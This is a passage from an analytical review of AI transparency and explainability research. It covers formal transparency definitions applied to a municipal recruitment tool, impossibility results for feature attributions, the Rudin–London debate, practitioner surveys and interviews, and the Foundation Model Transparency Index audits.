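Brännström and colleagues formally define transparency as a relation between a system and a role. They describe a role by the questions a person in it can legitimately ask, what that person knows of the system's structure from documents and training, and what they can read in logs and on screens. They represent the decision process as a network of "sites", which hold information, and "channels", which turn some pieces of information into others. Each question has a set of possible answers, and a network settles the question when it fits exactly one of them. The system is transparent to a role if the parts of the network that a person in that role can access settle all their questions.

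They applied this to the municipality's recruitment tool before it was installed. They interviewed recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider for more than ten hours in total, and read documents from both organisations. For senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each grade every CV on a four-point scale, then meet to agree a shortlist. Personality tests, interviews and reference checks follow. The tool instead filters out applicants who miss a mandatory requirement, interviews the others by chat, scores each answer separately and ranks the candidates.

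Structural answerability concerns questions that can be answered from the diagram of a single system. The answer to "Does the tool use the CV in scoring?" is clearly no, because the developers deliberately left CVs out. "Is the scoring automatic?" has no clear answer, because software scores most candidates but human evaluators score a minority, and the tool's output doesn't show which candidates were scored by humans. "How does the tool score free text?" can't be answered because the diagram shows nothing inside that step. If the step is an opaque language model, there may be little to add to the diagram.

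Compositional answerability concerns questions about the tool and the organisation together. The municipality could use the tool only to collect and filter applications, and staff would still assess everyone who met the mandatory requirements. It could let the tool replace the first grading as well, so that staff came to the shortlist meeting with the tool's ranking instead of their own impressions. Or it could replace the meeting with a cut-off score and reject candidates below it without anyone having looked at their applications. A fairness statistic calculated on the tool's scores alone would be the same in all three arrangements, although a scoring error would do much more damage in the last.

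Role-dependent answerability takes account of what each person can access. A rejected candidate knows what they typed and may imagine an interviewer who weighed each answer in light of the earlier ones, when the software scored each answer separately. An official hearing the candidate's appeal can see the questions, answers and scores, but not whether a person or a model gave the scores. If the tool gave uniformly low scores to a series of competent answers, the official could notice that something was odd but not find out why.

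Partial access to a system can be of little use. Suppose a recruiter sees six component scores and a total, but a hidden process can also affect the total. Brännström and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, the recruiter can't treat the six scores as the source of the total, because the hidden process may have overridden them. The same would apply to the bank if the vendor could adjust scores by hand without telling anyone.

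The table gives a few of their ratings. In the last column, the recruiter's answers are for candidates below the cut-off.

| Question | Before the tool | Tool filters applications | Tool also replaces first grading | Tool also replaces shortlist meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter: does this candidate meet the criteria? | Answerable | Answerable | Partly | Blocked |
| Recruiter: did we treat candidates consistently and without discrimination? | Answerable | Answerable | Answerable from the design, partly from actual cases | Blocked |
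| Appeals official: would the facts raised have changed the decision, going by the logs? | Partly | Partly | Blocked | Blocked |
| Appeals official: did staff follow the designed procedure, going by the logs? | Blocked | Blocked | Partly | Partly |

The tool makes most of these questions harder to answer, but it makes the last one easier, because the old shortlist meetings left only personal notes and rough grades. Assessing the tool alone would not have shown that the human process was opaque too.

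Brännström and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves by applying their definitions, and the three columns with the tool describe plans. Nobody tested whether real recruiters could answer the questions. The paper discloses that Mattias Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the assessment. Many of the poor ratings came from the unrecorded meetings and the undisclosed human scoring. As a result of the exercise, the municipality introduced new logging routines, and the provider had to disclose which candidates human evaluators had scored. Both changes improved transparency without requiring anyone to explain a language model.

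The definition deliberately ignores whether the recipient understands the answer. The paper's reason is that good presentation can't make up for an answer that the system doesn't support. That is fair, but it means a system can count as transparent to a candidate who understands nothing it provides. This account therefore leaves out the opacity that Burrell attributes to a lack of skill, as Creel's does.

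### What feature attributions cannot settle

One of the candidate's legitimate questions in the recruitment case was what would have changed the result. People often use feature attributions to answer such questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that for many models, the most popular attributions can't be relied on to answer them.

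Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between this output and the average output for a baseline group. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get if its effect were a model by itself. SHAP, the usual name for Lundberg and Lee's method of averaging over orders, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which moves in small steps from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up each input's effect along the way.

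The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the baseline group must include cases outside the range of changes the user asks about, and a single training example can be enough. Second, the model type must be flexible enough to behave near the applicant in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and to follow suitable straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but the three-weight loan formula is not.

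Suppose, for example, a bank scores people on income alone, and half the baseline group earns 30,000 and half 70,000. The applicant earns 50,000 and scores 560. Here are four models the bank might be using, each linear between the incomes shown (in thousands).

| Model | Score at 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | Baseline average | Income's share at 50 | Effect of earning 5,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
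| A | 520 | 540 | 560 | 580 | 680 | 600 | −40 | +10 |
| B | 600 | 580 | 560 | 540 | 600 | 600 | −40 | −10 |
| C | 420 | 540 | 560 | 580 | 620 | 520 | +40 | +10 |
| D | 540 | 560 | 560 | 560 | 660 | 600 | −40 | 0 |

With only one input, completeness requires the share to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline average. Income's share is −40 under both models A and B, yet a pay rise helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B. For anyone who earns between 40,000 and 60,000, models A and C produce the same score, but income's share is negative under A and positive under C because the models differ on people whose incomes are far from the applicant's. The bank could rule out B by requiring that the score never fall as income rises, but it still could not tell A from D, under which the pay rise makes no difference.

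Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. Under their assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any share at all, some model has both. They then consider every possible rule for using an attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls". A rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the first hypothesis when that one is true, taken for whichever model makes this probability lowest. Its sensitivity is the corresponding worst-case probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. The theorem states that

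specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

This result concerns the worst case. It doesn't show that an attribution misleads on any particular network, since networks trained on real data might rarely have awkward shapes like B. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average for a simple family of curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn at random from a normal distribution. At *x* = 1, and for suitable baselines, the attribution and the curve's slope have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time. In their experiments on trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to guessing in almost every test.

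The attributions are still correct. In model B, the applicant does score 40 points below the baseline average, but the −40 doesn't show that earning more would raise the score. For the three-weight formula, the attribution does support that kind of advice, because each input has the same effect for everyone.

There are other ways to answer the applicant's question. For very small changes, the gradient (the slope of the output at the applicant's own data) is reliable where complete and linear methods may not be. For larger ones, a user can run the model many times on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to detect whether the output depends on an input, provided that there is a known limit *L* on how fast the output can change. If the input varies by up to δ and the user cares about changes in output of at least ε, then *n* random queries detect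 the dependence with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/*L*δ)ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With *L* = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries reach 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs the user varies together. For ten, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, it takes about 20,000 queries to get above 90%.

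Querying a system repeatedly requires access to it. The bank can do this if the vendor allows test applicants, but the refused applicant can't. In the recruitment case, staff had no tools for rerunning the system with altered answers, which Brännström and colleagues judged almost as harmful as the missing records and the hidden human scoring. A provider could fix this by letting deployers run tests, without explaining anything.

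*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) extends the negative result and offers a partial way around it. It calls the picture from its theorems "significantly bleaker" than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, because standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for attributions that assign credit to groups of inputs instead of single ones. A lender could then say that income and address together lowered the score, but an applicant who wanted to know which one to change would learn less.

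*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a different problem, caused by "suppressor" variables. Suppose the bank's payment file counts real and false missed payments together, and another input counts only the false ones. A good model subtracts the second number from the first. If false entries occur at random, their number is unrelated to whether someone repays, yet SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give such an input a share. The share is faithful to the model, which uses the input. But an analyst who took it as evidence that false entries predict repayment would be wrong about borrowers, and might record a risk that doesn't exist.

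### Whether high-stakes decisions need an explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that organisations should stop attaching explanations to opaque models and use models that people can follow directly. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases.

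Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well may cite the wrong inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. On this view, ProPublica had found a pattern in the predictions and mistaken it for the calculation. (The pattern could still matter to anyone worried about unequal outcomes, whatever the inputs were.)

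Being wrong in some cases does not by itself make an explanation untrustworthy. Risk managers routinely use imperfect tests when they know the error rate and the consequences of an error. Creel, for example, accepts that LIME gives useful access to the features behind a single decision, even though the original system never computes the simple model that LIME fits. Rudin's objection is much stronger when nobody has measured how often an explanation is wrong for the kind of case at hand.

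Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance significantly. Rudin also reports that a model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

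Some of the case against COMPAS, however, is about secrecy. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary, so the term covers failures of both explainability and transparency. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could learn it from one sentence in the instructions, however complicated the model is. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the same definition and gives the example of Google, which replaced the US government's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. That example also doesn't separate harm caused by complexity from harm caused by secrecy.

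The best-known argument on the other side comes from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) examines the demand that a system justify its recommendations as an expert would, from a causal model of the domain and its governing principles. London replies that medicine often can't meet this standard itself. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that the drugs work justifies these prescriptions. London argues that where causal knowledge is this incomplete, demonstrated accuracy and reliability can matter more than an explanation, and insisting on one could deprive patients of a better diagnosis.

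Part of this dispute is empirical. *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* starts from the premise that the most powerful techniques often gain accuracy at the expense of explanation, a trade-off that Rudin disputes. If a simple model performs as well as an opaque one, London's argument gives no reason to choose the opaque one. For the loan score, which has few inputs, all meaningful, a bank should at least try the simple model first. Simple models are harder to build for X-rays or free text. Rudin believes that developers can add some forms of interpretability even to image models without losing accuracy, but this is much weaker than having a formula someone can check by hand.

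Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this preference alone is a reason to build interpretable systems. An accurate system does no good if doctors ignore it. For risk management, the relevant measure is therefore the accuracy of the doctor and the system together, which testing the model alone doesn't provide.

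### When conditions change after testing

London's comparison with drugs is weakest after approval. Aspirin's chemistry stays the same and human bodies change slowly, but a model's accuracy depends on the cases it is given, which can change within months. A model that is right in 95% of ordinary cases and 70% of unusual ones scores 94% on a test in which 4% of the cases are unusual. If unusual cases later make up 40% of the total, its accuracy falls to 85%, even though nobody has altered the model.

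A deployer who had the results for each group could have predicted this fall without an explanation of how the model works. London's position therefore reduces the need for explainability but increases the need for transparency, because the deployer has to know which cases the developer tested, how the model did on each kind of case, and when the developer last changed the model.

Group results help only if someone thought to test the right groups. Suppose the bank's clerks used to telephone every applicant who had recently moved, and lent only to those with secure jobs, so recent movers in the bank's records repaid unusually well. A network trained on these records learns to favour people who have just moved, and performs well on a test set from the same years. When the bank dismisses the clerks and relies on the network, it lends to movers whom the clerks would have turned away. The test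 did not reveal this risk. A formula with a bonus for having just moved would probably have prompted someone to ask why. Even a rough post hoc explanation might have done so, since the bank needed only a reason to investigate.

Monitoring would eventually reveal the problem, but how much harm occurs first depends on how quickly the results come in. A hospital that confirms each diagnosis with a laboratory test within days can notice a decline and withdraw the system, so London's approach works fairly well there. A bank may wait years for loans to go bad, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so for them it can't show the reliability that London would accept in place of an explanation.

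Understandable models can also fail without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, inflation raised the average loan score by ten points even though all three weights were visible. Rudin's approach makes such a fault easier to find once someone looks, but it doesn't replace monitoring.

Organisations that use large language models have no three-rule substitute for them. They can follow London's approach by using each system only for tasks they have tested it on and repeating the tests when conditions change. But the provider may replace the model behind the product, and the earlier results then apply to a system the organisation no longer uses. Unless the provider announces the replacement, the organisation has no reason to test again.

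## What practitioners say in surveys and interviews

People who build, buy and use AI systems make three complaints about opacity. Some can't get information they want, such as whether a system has had an independent audit. Some get an explanation of an output but can't follow or don't trust it. Others find that their colleagues all want "explainable" systems but mean different things by the word.

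### Information that does not reach users

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026. The respondents were 250 end users, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers or policy advisers. The questions covered 13 features that could make an AI tool more transparent. Six are "user-facing" features, which people may see while using the tool: labels on AI output, plain-language explanations, confidence indicators, usage limits, source citations, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The other seven are "governance" features: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy policies, and ways to report an error or request a review.

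Respondents rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. They also said whether a generative AI tool they had used recently or used regularly offered it, and could answer yes, no or unsure. Smith and colleagues put both results on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted one from the other:

importance = 100 × (average rating − 1) / 4

availability = 100 × yes answers / (yes answers + no answers)

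gap = importance − availability

Suppose 250 people rate the importance of independent audits at 4.2 on average, and 100 of them say audits are available for their tool, 100 say they aren't and 50 are unsure. Importance is then 80, availability is 50 and the gap is 30. The survey's actual results follow.

| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
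| Average availability | 46.9 | 65.1 | 60.2 |
| Average gap, main text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Average gap, figure note | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Gap for confidence indicators | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Say current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

The paper's main text and the note under one of its figures give slightly different average gaps, perhaps because one averages over features and the other over people, but the order of the groups is the same in both.

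Each gap is an importance rating minus the percentage of people who have the feature, so its size is hard to interpret. There is no reason to consider a feature with an importance of 75 adequately supplied once 75% of people have it. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two measures makes the size of the gaps uncertain. The comparison between groups is more reliable because all three rated the features about equally important, so comparing availability alone would give nearly the same result. People with larger gaps also tended to say that current practice served them less well (correlation of −0.50).

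Many respondents could not say whether a feature existed. Of the 400, 121 were unsure about independent audits, 112 about training data information and 97 about documentation. Only 10 to 35 were unsure about each user-facing feature. The availability formula excludes all of these answers because "I don't know" might mean that someone never looked for the feature, didn't understand it or had forgotten. In the example above, counting the 50 unsure people as lacking the feature would lower availability to 40 and raise the gap to 40. An audit does little for people who can't tell whether it took place, so the published gaps for governance features probably understate the problem.

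Builders and end users in the survey wanted mostly similar things from transparency. When asked what matters most in an AI tool, builders, end users and policymakers all chose protecting personal data and being able to trust that the output is accurate. When asked what transparency should achieve, every group had privacy among its top two goals. The other was safety and reliability for end users and policymakers, and fairness for builders. Builders cared more than end users about understanding how a tool works, but the differences are too small to account for the 18-point gap in availability between the two groups.

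Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to builders' greater power over which features exist and what form they take. The survey results are consistent with that explanation, but also with a simpler one, that builders know where to look. For example, 80% of builders and 66% of end users said that privacy information was available, and Smith and colleagues also suggest that technically literate people are better at finding and reading it. Builders may also have had different tools in mind, such as developer versions that display more information.

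Model cards and system cards are the clearest case of published information that people don't find. Fewer than a third of end users knew of either. Those who knew of system cards rated their usefulness 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. Publishing more cards would therefore do little for most end users unless the information also appeared somewhere they already look.

The figures for builders may be too favourable. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take surveys, and 110 through professional contacts. The paper's main text says most builders came from Prolific, but an appendix says they came mainly from the researchers' networks. If the appendix is right, many of these builders know people who study AI transparency and are more likely than most to have heard of model cards. About two thirds of all respondents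 live in the United States or South Africa, and about two thirds are under 35.

What people want also depends on the task. All respondents first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, and chose the three features they would find most useful. Sources, explanations and confidence indicators were the most popular in every group. When end users then imagined asking about a headache that had lasted four hours, the share who chose usage limits rose from 12% to 44%. When builders imagined choosing a model for a customer service chatbot, much like a bank buying a credit score, the share who chose at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers imagined checking a chatbot's summary of transparency standards, and did not shift towards governance features.

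People seem to want sources and reasons when they judge an answer, and documents, audits and test results when they choose a system. At a bank, procurement staff choose the scoring system and clerks deal with its results, so a survey of the clerks alone would miss much of what the bank needs to know before it signs the contract.

The demand for explanations in this survey should be interpreted with some caution. In the north pole scenario, 74% of respondents put the explanation among their three choices. In the sample they saw, the chatbot claimed to have reviewed several sources and selected the one with the strongest scientific consensus. A language model can produce that sentence whether or not it reviewed anything. Respondents wanted such a statement but could not check whether it was true.

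### Explanations that do not help

Specialists who work with explanation methods are less enthusiastic about them. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people from companies and universities in nine countries for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. The interviewees used explanation methods on systems that process text, for purposes such as detecting hate speech or matching CVs to jobs, and all of them had used SHAP, LIME or both. Eleven of the 15 (73%) said these methods were not sufficient for their goals.

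The interviewees had trouble telling whether an explanation was good. They rarely had a correct explanation to compare it with, since asking people to write one for each case is expensive. When two methods gave different explanations, they had no agreed test for choosing between them. Some methods were too slow for systems that have to respond immediately, and the usual methods became impractical on large language models. Interviewees also found that an explanation that made sense to them could mean nothing to a client.

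The interviewees said a useful explanation must reflect what the model actually does and be easy to understand. A specialist can tell from reading an explanation whether it is easy to understand, but not whether it is faithful to the model, so satisfaction is weak evidence of faithfulness. Any of the four satisfied interviewees could have been relying on wrong attributions, and some of the other 11 may have had accurate attributions that their clients couldn't follow.

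The 73% figure also comes from a small, self-selected group. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15, and people frustrated with explanation methods may have been more willing to take part. The researchers warn against generalising from the percentages. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024 and mostly concerned systems that sort text into categories, so they provide little evidence about the chatbots and agents that many organisations have adopted since.

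Some practitioners already distrusted these methods in 2023. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, surveyed 52 builders and interviewed seven more. Of the 19 people who answered the question about whether they trusted explanations of a model's behaviour, 12 (63%) distrusted them, seven were sceptical or unsure, and none trusted them fully. Some respondents had seen the tools produce misleading or wrong explanations.

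Builders in the Mozilla study also reported that domain experts, such as doctors, often didn't admit when they couldn't follow an explanation, so developers had no reason to improve it. A bank that monitors its explanations by counting complaints could wrongly conclude that they are clear, because clerks who were embarrassed to ask would rarely complain.

The Mozilla sample was narrow because Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky sought out people who already worked on AI transparency. More than half of the 52 did not finish the survey. But these builders should have been among the people best able to use explanation tools, which makes their distrust more striking. They worked on transparency mainly to debug models and make them more accurate, and legal compliance and audits were among their least common reasons. The survey took place before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the order may have changed.

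Some builders withhold explanations deliberately. A respondent who worked on fraud detection told the Mozilla researchers that explaining why the system had blocked a payment would teach fraudsters how it caught them. In such cases, the developer may have a good explanation, and the customer's complaint is about access to it.

Explanations can also fail because the recipient lacks the background to use them. In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. The interviewees included data scientists, software architects and an AI safety expert, mostly from the car industry and firms that sell AI systems. The researchers asked how interviewees defined and provided explainability, what made it difficult and what they had to trade off against it, then sorted the difficulties into eight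 categories. The most common difficulty, mentioned by ten interviewees, was communicating with people who have no technical background. Seven mentioned the lack of standard approaches, and six mentioned the difficulty of understanding the model themselves.

One of the data scientists called this knowledge gap "the biggest gripe in the industry". Interviewees who used SHAP or LIME to meet legal requirements said people unfamiliar with these tools might still not fully understand the results. The study's summary of how interviewees provide explainability lists no standard practice for eight of the 14. If two teams in the same company have no standard practice, a risk manager may be unable to compare their explanations.

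### What finance professionals and clinicians ask for

Most of the people in these studies build AI systems, and those who have to answer for the systems' decisions face other pressures. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025 and asked how explainability ranked against accuracy, compliance, cost and speed. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as requirements for any system, and considered a system that failed either one a liability no matter how transparent it was. Cost and speed determined what was practical. Ease of understanding influenced whether staff trusted a system, used it and could defend its decisions.

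Financial firms can still need explanations despite this ranking, because a lender that must give reasons for a refusal can't comply with the law without them. An interviewee who ranks compliance above explainability may therefore be counting the legally required explanation as compliance, and counting only the further explanation staff would like as explainability. The two overlap too much for the interviews to show how much each is worth on its own.

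Explainability was the top AI issue between financial firms and their supervisors in a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, and the consulting firm EY. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, describes this result once as the top issue that firms raise with regulators and once as the top issue that the two sides discuss. The second description also mentions the "black box nature" of some algorithms. Neither description shows whether the firms lack documents from their vendors, lack a way to explain a particular decision, or disagree with supervisors about how much explanation is enough.

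The most detailed recent evidence in medicine comes from six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, described in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026). The workshops began with 31 people, including 11 health professionals, four patients, three medical students, two representatives of caregivers and parents, and technical and administrative staff. Four more people joined later, and 20 to 29 attended each session.

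The first workshop deliberately began without a definition of transparency. Of the 29 people who answered the opening questionnaire, all had used AI privately and 24 had used it at work, but 13 had never encountered the notion of AI transparency. Yet 25 of the 29 rated it important or very important, so at least nine people gave a high rating to an idea that was new to them. A high importance rating may therefore be weak evidence of what someone wants. The same may be true of the survey by Smith and colleagues, in which every group rated each of the 13 features almost 4 or higher out of 5 on average.

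The workshops avoided this problem by asking about particular uses. Bjelogrlic and colleagues described five, ranging from a public symptom chatbot, through a tool that decides which patients doctors see first, to one that recommends treatment. For each use, participants rated how much of various kinds of transparency they would require before accepting it. They required more as the AI came closer to deciding on treatment and the perceived risk rose. They considered human review of automated decisions the most critical indicator, with 84% singling it out.

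Human review is not transparency as most of the official texts define it. Telling patients that a doctor checks every AI diagnosis would give them information about the system, but the check itself is a safeguard. The participants seem to have used "transparency" for whatever would make them willing to accept the system. If a hospital sent their list to a vendor as "transparency requirements", the vendor could supply every document requested but not the most critical item, human review, because only the hospital can arrange for its own doctors to check the output.

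Before one workshop, participants had a briefing of up to 20 minutes on black box models, post hoc explanations, models that are interpretable by design and the limits of each. They then rated the five uses again, and their requirements hardly changed. One possible reason is that explanation methods don't address what they were asking for. When participants listed their own ideas at the start, they most often mentioned where information came from, whether AI was involved and what data it used. But 20 minutes may also have been too short, and there was no comparison group without the briefing. Bjelogrlic and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of their method, and don't claim that the ratings of one self-selected panel would hold elsewhere.

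The final workshop turned the requirements into proposals that a hospital could carry out. Participants judged 151 of them and accepted 79 without changes. Someone buying a system can put each accepted proposal into a contract or a procedure, which makes these proposals more useful to them than a general demand for openness.

### Whether practitioners confuse the two words

None of these studies asked participants to distinguish transparency from explainability, so the evidence that practitioners confuse them is indirect. Some of it comes from participants' definitions. Habiba and colleagues found that five of their 14 interviewees defined explainability in terms of transparency and trust. One of them said a system needs explainability to be generally acceptable when a lack of transparency makes acceptance difficult. Six others defined it as understanding how a system reaches its decisions,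 which is close to the usual technical meaning.

The interviews do not establish that five of the 14 interviewees were confused. Habiba and colleagues created the categories themselves, and one of the five spoke of turning a black box into a white box, which fairly describes making a model understandable. Others may have meant that explanations help make a system transparent, as recital 27 of the AI Act implies. The researchers also showed interviewees slides about explainability just beforehand, which could have influenced their definitions.

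Better evidence comes from how practitioners respond when someone asks for an explanation. One data scientist in the study responds with tests and performance metrics in plain language. A safety expert in the car industry thought that a model's inner workings would overwhelm users and suggested giving them measures of performance and robustness instead. These measures show how well a system works, but not how it reached an output. They may be more useful to a client deciding whether to buy the system. But an applicant who asked why they were refused and was told that the score is right 94% of the time would have received transparency instead of an explanation.

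Dhaini and colleagues asked their interviewees to distinguish explainability from interpretability. Seven of the 15 considered the terms interchangeable. Ten nevertheless associated explainability with the reasons for a model's output, and ten associated interpretability with the model's internal workings. The practitioners used the terms more consistently than the academic researchers did. These answers show disagreement about vocabulary, but they aren't evidence about transparency.

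Researchers mix the terms too. Smith and colleagues list model cards and system cards among explainability tools in their background section, but their survey classifies such documents as a governance feature, separate from plain-language explanations. The survey's classification fits better, because a model card doesn't explain any particular output. In a diagram of the trade-off with accuracy, Evite and colleagues label one axis "Explainability (Transparency & Ease of Understanding)". Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky are more careful and state that explainability is only one part of transparency.

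The most direct evidence comes from watching practitioners work. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) observed eight engineers and researchers at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck. Requirements engineering (RE) is the work of finding out what a system must do, writing it down and checking the result. The participants worked in groups on a real driver assistance feature that safety regulations require, and said aloud what they were thinking. They used several standard techniques at each stage, such as interviews and brainstorming to collect requirements.

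The participants had no shared understanding of what counts as an explanation. In the brainstorming sessions, the discussion drifted towards performance and safety, which were more familiar and easier to measure. When participants wrote the requirements as structured sentences, those for explainability frequently overlapped with those for transparency, fairness and accountability, and many were too vague to test. When the groups later reviewed them, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone understand the system. Those who checked the requirements against the law struggled with its abstract terms and had no lawyer present to help.

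A requirement for the loan score could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the bank writes that "clerks must receive clear information about each score". The vendor could meet this with a leaflet on how accurate the score is, or with a list of the three largest deductions for each applicant. If the bank wanted the deductions but received the leaflet, it would have no basis for rejecting it. Its staff might not notice the problem until a refused applicant asked for reasons.

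Unlike interviews, the Daimler Truck study doesn't rely on people's own accounts of how they work. But its results are early and come from eight people at one company, where one of the researchers works. The researchers found the participants through existing contacts. The study doesn't report how many requirements overlapped, and some overlap is legitimate, since a log of a system's inputs can serve both transparency and explainability. The exercise also ended with the written requirements, before anyone had built or bought a system from them, so it doesn't show whether engineers or a vendor would have supplied the wrong thing or asked what was meant.

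## Audits of the documentation developers publish

Finding out whether a developer has published its test results means reading its documents, because a survey can only record whether people believe it has. Several research groups now do this systematically for large models, model cards on public websites and AI agents.

### How an audit works

The auditors fix a list of items, read what each developer has published, score every item, and let the developers contest the scores. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023 ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into the model (such as data and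 computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens once people use it.

The team contacted 23 companies, and seven prepared reports on themselves. For six others, the researchers searched public documents, with an AI agent searching in parallel. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then respond. On average, they clarified or corrected their disclosures on 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost ten points. The scores of companies that did not respond may therefore be too low.

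One indicator covers the methods a developer used to acquire its model's data. For o3, OpenAI answered with a sentence from the system card, which says the training data included public information from the internet, information from third-party partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the university research centre behind the index, scores this answer 0. The sentence introduces the sources with "including", so a reader can't tell whether the list is complete. It also leaves out synthetic data (material that other models generated), which the index treats as a separate way of acquiring data. A bank could not tell from this answer whether o3 had learned from another model's output.

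Since 2025, a company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it, so a point does not always mean that the information is public. For example, a developer that rents its computers can name the cloud provider that knows how much electricity the training used.

### What the 17-point fall means

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Average score | Highest score |
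|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from the change in method. Companies writing their own reports could add facts they had never published, and did so for about 17 indicators on average.

Most of the 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by eight or nine points. The five companies that left the index had scored above average in 2024, and their departure accounts for about three more points. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from roughly 55 to 49, which accounts for the remaining five or six.

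Even among those nine companies, the changes in score varied widely. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while the other four each lost fewer than ten points. Mistral had also stopped preparing its own report. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, and those that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. Without Mistral, the average fell by only one or two points.

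The indicators changed as well. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. They also made some indicators harder to satisfy. A company could previously earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model can do, but now has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for in the last phase of development. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore have lost points. Separating the effect of the new list from real changes in disclosure would require scoring the 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators.

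The evidence of a decline is better for particular disclosures. In 2024, AI21 Labs stated that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. In 2025, neither company gave the same information about its newer model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

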